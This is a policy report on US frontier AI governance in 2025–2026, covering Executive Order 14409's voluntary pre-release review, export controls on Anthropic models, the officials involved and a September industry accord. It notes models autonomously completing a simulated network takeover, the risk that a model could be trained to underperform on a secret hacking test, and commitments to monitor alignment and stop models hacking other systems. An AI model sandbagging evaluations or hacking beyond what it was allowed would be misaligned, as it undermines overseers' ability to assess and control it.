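# The Trump administration's pressure on frontier AI policy and the debate over overregulation

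## From a promise of deregulation to government review of AI models

In 2026 the administration of President Donald Trump began reviewing the most powerful American artificial intelligence (AI) models before their release, and in some cases it decided who could use them. Trump had taken office in January 2025 promising to lift rules from AI developers so that the United States would stay ahead of its rivals, especially China. The reversal started a debate about overregulation, meaning government intervention whose costs exceed its benefits when compared with a stated alternative. RANE, a risk analysis company, warned on June 29, 2026 that limits on releasing and exporting American models threatened to slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center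 for American Progress, argues that Trump took a power to license AI models without explicit authority from Congress. Conner's objection is mainly about authority rather than cost, so a reader can accept it without accepting RANE's, or the reverse.

### Frontier models, closed and open

The dispute is over frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The definition is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model when someone releases a better one. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

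A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the developer sets through training. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who can.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines or on those of cloud companies under contract with it. A user's text travels over the internet to those machines, which compute a reply and send it back. The developer charges by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Because every request passes through machines that the developer or its contractors control, the developer can refuse a request, drop a customer or change the model overnight.

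An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the usual reasons for wanting such models. Startups can build on them without depending on a single supplier, businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data they cannot send to an outside company, and academics need access to the weights for rigorous experiments.

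A government order can cut off access to a closed model more completely than to an open-weight one. If officials compel the developer of a closed model to stop serving it, every customer loses access at once, since none of them holds a copy. This happened in June 2026, when Commerce Department export controls took two Anthropic models offline. Officials could also order the developer of an open-weight model to take down its download page, but copies already downloaded would still work. Many users of large open-weight models rent them from hosting companies because the hardware is expensive. A government can shut down hosts within its reach, but hosts in other countries would continue to operate.

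### What the administration promised in 2025

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, Trump revoked the AI order that President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. It was one of 78 revoked actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Biden had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations and to report on models with potential military applications, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Conner, a Trump critic at the Center for American Progress, counts only two main categories of regulation in Biden's order and considers both small compared with what Trump later assembled.

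Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. He also gave advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

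Vice President JD Vance took this message to an AI summit in Paris on February 11, saying the speech was about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off and would unfairly benefit the companies already on top. To support the second argument, Vance cited Europe's data protection law, saying that small firms face endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, so some block European users. The Washington Times (2025) reported the speech's most quoted line, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

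Trump was relaxed about Chinese competition at this stage. When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek's cheap and capable open model threatened national security, he called it "a very good development, not a bad development". The Internet Governance Project, a research group that favours open markets in technology, welcomed the answer but left open whether the new administration would put competition ahead of national security controls. American companies expressed more concern, which may have been partly tactical. In submissions to the White House that spring, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence of the competitive threat and Meta argued that open models were essential to beating China, according to eNCA's *Trump's call for AI deregulation gets strong backing from Big Tech*. Google, like its peers, opposed state-by-state regulation.

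The Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025, under the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, then acting as national security adviser. Under its first heading, on removing red tape, agencies were to find and repeal rules that hindered AI, consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money, and reopen Federal Trade Commission cases that burdened the industry. The plan described the decision to publish a model's weights as "fundamentally up to the developer". AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the plan in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) as applying mainly to government and not to private companies.

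The plan recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The reasoning was that dangerous abilities in American models would show what foreign adversaries would soon have. Government testing was therefore part of the programme from the start, though the plan contains no power to delay a release. The plan also calls for strong export controls on sensitive technology, with chips and chipmaking equipment as the main examples, so the promise of deregulation never extended to trade with adversaries.

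In the third passage, the White House said it wanted to export American hardware, models and software to every willing ally, and warned that failing to meet demand "would be an unforced error, causing these countries to turn to our rivals". A year later, critics made much the same argument against the administration's own restrictions.

The last big policy document of 2025 was aimed at the states. Trump's December 11 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes and calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law might force models to produce false results.

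An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state's law, so Trump used indirect means:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws. States on the list would lose part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
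- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state rules that alter a model's truthful outputs.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a bill for Congress. It had to leave alone otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) and on the states' own purchases of AI.

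At the end of 2025, the administration consistently said it wanted few rules on developers, set by the federal government. But it had moved against state laws before Congress had passed a national standard to replace them, so when a national security problem with AI models appeared a few months later, the executive branch had to deal with it using its existing powers.

### What changed in spring 2026

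The problem was that new models could break into computers. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. The company reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering, and it also wrote many programs to exploit them.

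Anthropic gave access to Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the work and was talking to US officials about the model's abilities. According to its announcement, Anthropic itself decided to hold Mythos back, based on its own assessment of the risk.

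A company has some interest in making its product sound formidable, so an outside test was valuable. Britain's AI Security Institute described its test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It first gave the model isolated hacking puzzles, and Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then tested it on a simulated corporate network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had told the model to attack and given it network access. The result therefore supports the claim that Mythos could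 take over small, poorly defended systems, but the institute could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

Within a month, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it similarly skilled to Mythos. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos in the same comparison, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Mythos figure differs from the earlier 73%, and the three-point gap between the models is too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete the simulated network attack, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On April 30, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

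This weakened the case for relying on one company's restraint, since a competitor was now selling a model with much the same skill. The AI Security Institute regards hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in models' ability to program and work independently, which would make it hard to keep out of any strong new model. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both came in well above either trend, though the institute was unsure whether two models amounted to a new trend.

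The government reacted quickly. In early May, Axios, citing the New York Times, reported that the White House was considering an executive order to give the government a formal role in vetting all new AI models before release. A working group of officials and technology executives would design the process. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but not the power to block them. White House staff had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Separately, the White House cyber office was drafting a framework under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them. On May 5, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

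Much of this account came from unnamed sources, and a White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation. But within a month Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary early access to models for the government. The sources at AI companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating, partly to get defensive tools to defenders sooner and partly to head off harsher measures. The Commerce agreements fit comfortably within the 2025 plan, which had recommended testing in partnership with developers. Giving the government a say in when a model is released, and to whom, would go well beyond that plan.

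### Timeline from January 2025

- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Biden's AI order.
- January 23, 2025: Trump makes "global AI dominance" national policy and orders an action plan.
- February 11, 2025: Vance speaks against excessive AI regulation in Paris.
- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- Around March 2026: The Pentagon declares Anthropic a "supply chain risk".
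- April 7, 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public.
- April 30, 2026: Britain's AI Security Institute rates GPT-5.5 as comparable to Mythos in cyber skill.
- May 5, 2026: The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 9, 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected users, according to mythos.one, an unofficial guide.
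- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public loses access.
- June 26, 2026: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.
- July 8, 2026: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- Early August 2026: The administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework for frontier models and keeps the text secret.
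- September 1, 2026: Anthropic makes Fable 5.1 generally available, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.
- October 6, 2026: Anthropic opens a three-tier programme that gives vetted security professionals access to its most capable models.

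## Which officials shape the policy, and how well their roles are documented

No single official ran the administration's AI policy in 2026, and one of the most influential people on it had already left the White House staff. An office has formal authority when a law or signed order gives it a decision to make. Coordination inside the White House means bringing the departments together, settling their disputes and deciding what reaches the president. A person has informal influence if Trump listens to them, whatever their title.

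Public documents record officials' formal authority, but there is little public evidence of their coordination or informal influence. Most accounts of these therefore come from officials and industry figures who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Official | Post in 2026 | Main kind of involvement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | President | Formal authority | On the record: signed orders and public statements |
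| Howard Lutnick | Commerce Secretary | Formal authority | His signature on the June export controls; anonymous sources for his standing with Trump |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | Formal authority and coordination | Text of the June order; anonymous sources for his wider influence |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff until November | Coordination | One public statement; otherwise mostly anonymous sources |
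| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director until November | Formal consulting role and coordination | Text of the June order; anonymous sources for his disputes |
| David Sacks | AI and crypto czar until early 2026, then an outside adviser | Informal influence | Anonymous sources in several outlets |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI adviser, with plans to leave in June | Coordination | Press descriptions, with little on specific decisions |
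| JD Vance | Vice President | Public advocacy | The 2025 Paris speech; no role in the June order |

### Who holds formal authority

The main document is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2 and which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It makes three departments responsible for designing the voluntary review of new models:

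- the Treasury, under Bessent
- the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA)
- Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks

They must consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary. The NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those that pass a threshold on a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA director must first consult the science adviser, the head of CISA and the national cyber director, whose White House office coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government.

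The order also directs Bessent to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), questions giving this job to the Treasury, because much of the government's technical expertise is in agencies that the Treasury only has to consult. CSIS also takes the chief of staff's role as a sign that the White House put political expertise ahead of technical expertise. That interpretation seems too strong to me based on the order's text alone.

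The order lists the chief of staff among the officials to consult, but only "through the National Cyber Director". The sentence on who designates models does not mention the chief of staff.

Lutnick's power is separate from the June order, which leaves existing legal authorities untouched. He signed the June 12 letter whose export controls took two Anthropic models offline. Six days later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed him first among the people in charge. By then he was leading meetings on the sidelines of the G7 summit about expanding access to advanced models, while Chris Fall, the head of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, held technical meetings in Washington. The letter is a matter of record, unlike the account of Lutnick's standing. Unnamed sources told Axios that colleagues had once seen him as out of favour for going off message on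 television, and a senior official said he was now "doing a great job".

The order gives Vance no role, and Axios left him off its June list. His Paris speech shows what he thought about AI regulation in early 2025, but it is not evidence that he shaped the 2026 decisions.

### The signing that Trump called off

The best-known case of informal influence came on Thursday, May 21, when Trump was about to sign an earlier version of the order. Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard* cites a Washington Post report that science adviser Michael Kratsios, White House staff secretary Will Scharf and Cairncross had briefed Sacks earlier that week. Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was a former White House "czar" for AI and crypto, an informal title for an adviser who coordinates policy across agencies. He told them he could accept the order.

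On a Wednesday, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call*, an essay by Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) for the legal site Lawfare.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes the reason Trump gave reporters on the record that day: "I didn't like certain aspects of it." He added that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that. He did not say which aspects he disliked, and he did not mention Sacks.

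*White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), a Politico article, gives the most detailed account of Sacks's part. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks had taken part in a review of the order that week and that colleagues believed he was generally happy with it. On Wednesday night he began to object, partly because he feared that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. On Thursday morning, the official said, Sacks called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

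There are other explanations, and they do not exclude this one:

- **Other callers.** Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios. Neither company immediately responded to its questions. Musk has denied killing the order, as The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports, though he could have spoken to Trump without changing his mind.
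- **Missing chief executives.** Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly due to absences. Several chief executives could not come at such short notice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send more junior people.
- **Trump's own views.** One source told Axios that the main reason was simply that Trump "just hates regulation".

Several news organisations reported that Sacks intervened, but all relied on unnamed sources and may have shared some of them. The official who supplied the most damaging details worked in the White House, which Sacks had just taken by surprise. Still, the reason Trump gave in public closely matches the argument Politico attributes to Sacks, so the call probably mattered. It is harder to tell whether Trump needed much persuading.

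Sacks did not speak for the whole industry either. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters the week before that the company believed in working with the government on safety. Cai and colleagues say OpenAI supported the order's outline. Other companies wanted changes, above all a shorter review.

Frazier and Rozenshtein mainly fault the White House for having no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI. They concede that the order had drawbacks, since a 90-day wait matters in a fast-moving race and a power to help choose early users lets officials pick winners. But they argue that cancelling the order would not keep the government out of AI. Officials would keep getting access to models through back channels, on terms that varied by case, and might overreact when a serious attack came. Lutnick's export controls, which followed within three weeks, fit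 that warning fairly well, although by then Trump had signed the order after all.

### What changed between the draft and the signed order

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross worked to revive the order. Executives at several large AI companies also told officials that the White House could not put off an order forever because models were becoming more powerful. Staff worked through the weekend, and on Monday, June 1, Wiles and Bessent attended a high-level meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved a revised text that night, aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed the order in private.

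These details come from unnamed officials and other people familiar with the talks, but anyone can check how the text changed. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the leaked May draft in full. Setting it beside the signed order turns up two differences of substance:

- The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered frontier model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The signed order allows up to 30.
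- The draft had the departments consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency within the Commerce Department. The signed order has them consult the Commerce Secretary, through that director.

The rest is nearly identical, with small edits such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". The lobbying firm BGR identified the same two changes.

According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source credited Sacks with the 30-day limit, with keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and with confining the order to advanced models. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the sentence ruling out mandatory licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary, applied only to covered frontier models, and contained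 that sentence word for word. Sacks may have secured those points earlier in the drafting, but his stopping the ceremony can account for the 60-day cut at most.

The cut was itself a compromise, since industry officials had asked for 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

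### How Wiles came to coordinate AI policy

Wiles was a political strategist, and the reporting mentions no background in AI policy. Anthropic's dispute with the government drew her in. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides were in court when Anthropic announced Mythos in April. On April 17 she and Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to people briefed on the meeting who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). One of them said the matter had reached Wiles because everyone was complaining.

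Her main public statement came on May 6, when she wrote on X that Trump and his administration "are not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cybersecurity. Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported that the post came amid questions about whether the government would screen new models. The statement does not describe her own job.

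Accounts of Wiles's role in AI policy differ. In mid-June Axios wrote that she had not typically been involved in it day to day, though she had been receptive to Bessent's worries about Mythos and the financial system. After she left her post as chief of staff, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, who had orchestrated the departments and agencies working on AI. The accounts may both be right if her role grew over the summer, or if she settled disputes between departments without following the policy from day to day. The eight months are approximate, since only seven passed between the Mythos announcement and her replacement.

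Bessent's influence began with his outreach to the banks. Fortune (2026) reported that he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos soon after the model was announced. He later became Amazon's contact when it raised safety concerns about Anthropic, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. One source told Axios that the private sector trusted him as "a sober actor". A person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the June order freed him to explore talks with China on a similar framework.

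According to Axios' unnamed sources, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, replied on the record that the two men were part of a team "working closely together", but she did not address either complaint. Both men still cooperated on reviving the order.

### Security officials did not agree among themselves

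Politico reported in late May that the White House was split into three camps on AI policy. Its reporting drew on two anonymous senior officials, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). Sacks belonged to the camp that wanted light rules so that American companies could compete with China. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism* relays that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led another, which wanted greater barriers around models like Mythos for fear that China would get hold of them. Bessent was in the third.

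Hegseth and Bessent both took the security risk seriously, but they differed over Anthropic. Hegseth had been openly hostile to the company, and one source told Axios that Bessent was "the more reasonable actor" of the two. Others went further than either man on formal rules. CSIS notes that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated a licensing system modelled on drug approval. Outside government, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged the president to require testing of advanced models.

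The argument continued after the June order. In mid-September, the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails.

In public, Trump repeatedly emphasized America's lead in AI. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he largely dismissed technology leaders' September warnings about rapid AI development. After meeting AI executives on September 29, he said that the leaders of several companies had signed a voluntary accord providing for internal and external reviews of their work. This is consistent with his May 21 remarks but fits less easily with the export controls his Commerce Secretary had imposed in June. Trump's public remarks are therefore a poor guide to what his departments will do.

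Sacks's position also looks more consistent than it might at first. In September he backed the idea of a slowdown in AI development but told technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He objected to the government running a slowdown, but companies were still free to slow down by themselves.

### The departures, and who has taken over

The camp that favoured light rules was the first to lose people from the White House staff. Sacks gave up the czar's post early in 2026 and took joint charge of a council that advises the president on science and technology. He kept his access to Trump, as the May episode showed. Krishnan, whom Axios describes as a key architect of the administration's AI agenda alongside Sacks, planned to leave by the end of June. Baasch remained to represent their views.

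Technical staff also left. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October, and Fall resigned as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They were the people who could discuss test results with the companies, so their departures probably affected how the policy was carried out more than how it was decided.

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence since August, as his new AI czar. Clayton previously worked as a federal prosecutor and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Trump also put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others. Its other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Clayton does not fully fit either side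 of the earlier argument. He has called superintelligence a "national security issue", but NPR reports that he rejects calls to pause its development, arguing that other countries would continue.

Wiles left her post a month later. On November 6, days after Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections, Trump announced that her deputy, Stephen Miller, would replace her as chief of staff on November 9. Whisnant (2026), in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*, quotes Trump as saying that she would move to his "Political Operation" and Wiles as calling the job "the honor of a lifetime". The White House's *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026) confirms the succession. Neither Trump nor Wiles linked the change to AI.

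Cairncross followed on November 19, and accounts of his exit conflict. The first report, Isenstadt and Curi's *Scoop* (2026), called the departure amicable. Two sources said he did not want to serve two more years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) compares this with later accounts. Two White House officials told Axios that Miller had pushed him out, and one of them said he lacked strong cyber credentials. Another official told The Hill that the White House had let him go with Trump's support. The White House confirmed that he was leaving, but the reasons all come from unnamed people.

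Trump first chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to run the cyber office on an acting basis, but the plan changed within days. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*, reported that Trump would nominate Davies for the permanent job and that Clayton would be acting director until the Senate confirmed her. In the meantime, she would assist him as a senior adviser. Clayton confirmed the arrangement in a statement.

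Clayton has the strongest documented claim to Wiles's coordinating role. He leads the AI task force, runs the intelligence community and, as acting cyber director, holds the consulting role the June order gives that office. Miller inherited the chief of staff's smaller role under the same order. Reports attribute only one specific action on cyber or AI policy to him, the removal of Cairncross, and they rely on anonymous officials for that claim. Bessent keeps his duties under the order, but the November announcements gave him no new ones.

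How long this will last depends partly on the Senate. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), a former CISA official said the changes could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official responded that Clayton intended to fill the cyber post only until Davies is confirmed. If the Senate does not vote before January, the decision will pass to a Democratic majority.

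## The voluntary review of new models, and how voluntary it is

Executive Order 14409 asks developers to show their most powerful models to the government before other outsiders get them, but developers can decline without breaking any rule. Yet less than four weeks after Trump signed the order, OpenAI held back a new model at the White House's request, and critics doubt that such requests leave a company much choice.

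### What section 3 of the order sets up

One short section of the order, published in the Federal Register, describes the review. The three departments in charge had 60 days, until August 1, to set it up.

Officials first had to develop a classified test of how good a model is at hacking, and set the level at which it becomes a covered frontier model. Only cyber skill counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered on that ground. There are good reasons to keep the test secret, since a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But secrecy also prevents a developer from running the test itself to find out whether its model would be covered. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

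The NSA director then decides whether a model passes the threshold. Developers can ask for this decision while the model is still under development. The order doesn't specify whether the director may designate a model whose developer never asked. Designation only identifies the models that the rest of the process covers, so it creates no duty for the developer.

Once a model is designated, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These conditions matter to developers because reviewers may ask for a lot of information. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says participating companies could face probing questions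 about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. It adds that collecting such details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

The 30-day limit covers only the period when the government has the model and the trusted partners do not. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before everyone else gets it, so the total wait could be much longer than a month. The order also sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and no procedure for what happens if reviewers find something alarming late in the 30 days.

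The last step is choosing the trusted partners, the organisations that may use the model before its general release. Developers are to "collaborate with the Federal Government" on the selection, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A separate section on defending American networks suggests who might benefit. It directs officials to make covered models available, where appropriate, to government agencies and to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order has no procedure for settling disagreements between a developer and the government over which partners to choose.

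The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for building new models or making them available, and it mentions frontier models specifically.

That sentence means officials cannot cite section 3 as authority to block a release. But section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used its authority over exports to take two Anthropic models offline. Section 5 also denies outsiders any right to enforce the order in court. A developer that thought officials had made the voluntary review compulsory could not sue them under the order, though it might have a case under another law.

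The Congressional Research Service describes the result as oversight "stopping short of formal licensing", and most of its concerns are that the review might be too weak. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the testing would get. As written, the scheme looks more likely to miss dangerous models than to hold back harmless ones.

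### GPT-5.6 and the list of early users

The first big case came on June 26, before the framework existed, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the White House had asked it to restrict the model to vetted organisations. The departments still had five weeks to finish the test, the threshold and the rules for taking part. On July 9, the Congressional Research Service still listed the definition of a covered frontier model as work to be done.

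So officials were using the last step of the process, the agreed list of early users, before they had announced the first step, the test. They may have had a working version of the test by then, and the NSA may well have run it on GPT-5.6. But no outsider could have checked whether the model was over the threshold, because there was no public threshold.

CNBC reported in July that officials were dictating access to the model. The White House denied that it approves releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because choosing who gets a model early is different from approving its public launch. Axios's July 8 report that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch is harder to reconcile with the denial. Officials might say that they had merely withdrawn a request, but for a company waiting to sell its model, that differs little from an approval.

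Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected users in April, but it made that decision itself and could add customers at any time. With GPT-5.6, the government asked for the limit and, if CNBC is right, also controlled the list of users. A bank left off Anthropic's list could ask the company for access, but one left off OpenAI's may not have known whom to ask.

The restriction lasted about 12 days, from June 26 to the report that it was ending. That is well within the 30 days the order allows for government-only access, but the two periods are not equivalent because early users already had GPT-5.6 during the restriction.

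### The unpublished framework

In late July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that a final text could end weeks of uncertainty about the review process, what counts as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

The administration met its August 1 deadline, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later confirmed that the text was still unpublished as concern about AI threats grew.

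The order does not require this secrecy. It calls for the test to be classified, but not the framework, which is supposed to be a voluntary arrangement with private companies. The White House could keep the hacking tasks secret and publish the procedures, such as how a developer applies, how long each stage lasts and who chooses the partners. Some of the framework may be sensitive enough to withhold, but it is hard to think of a reason to withhold all of it from companies that might want to join.

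According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the companies that had read the review framework by September were large ones, and open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish it. The framework reportedly exempts open models, but developers who have not seen the text cannot check the terms of the exemption.

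This puts smaller companies at a disadvantage even if the rules treat everyone alike. A firm that has read the framework can plan a launch around it, booking tests and warning customers in advance. A startup nearing the frontier has to either guess whether its model is covered or start the review by asking the government.

In October, Center for American Progress analyst Adam Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A rule against sharing could affect safety testing abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute produced some of the best public evidence on what Mythos could do, and such a rule might keep future American models from the institute or delay its tests until after release.

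### The September order and the accord

On September 29 Trump signed another executive order and, separately, an accord with AI companies. The two are easy to confuse because both use his new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", or SI. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the order instructs federal agencies to use SI as the preferred term in official documents and communications.

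The accord, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has more substance. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies' main promises are to put "robust internal controls" in place and work with an "independent external auditor" to check that the controls work. Each company will also set up a board committee to examine the internal and external auditors' findings.

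Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls are supposed to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, where alignment means how far a model behaves as its developer intends. The companies also promised to give the staff who oversee models enough power to stop the models from hacking into other systems. Hacking was already a concern because OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

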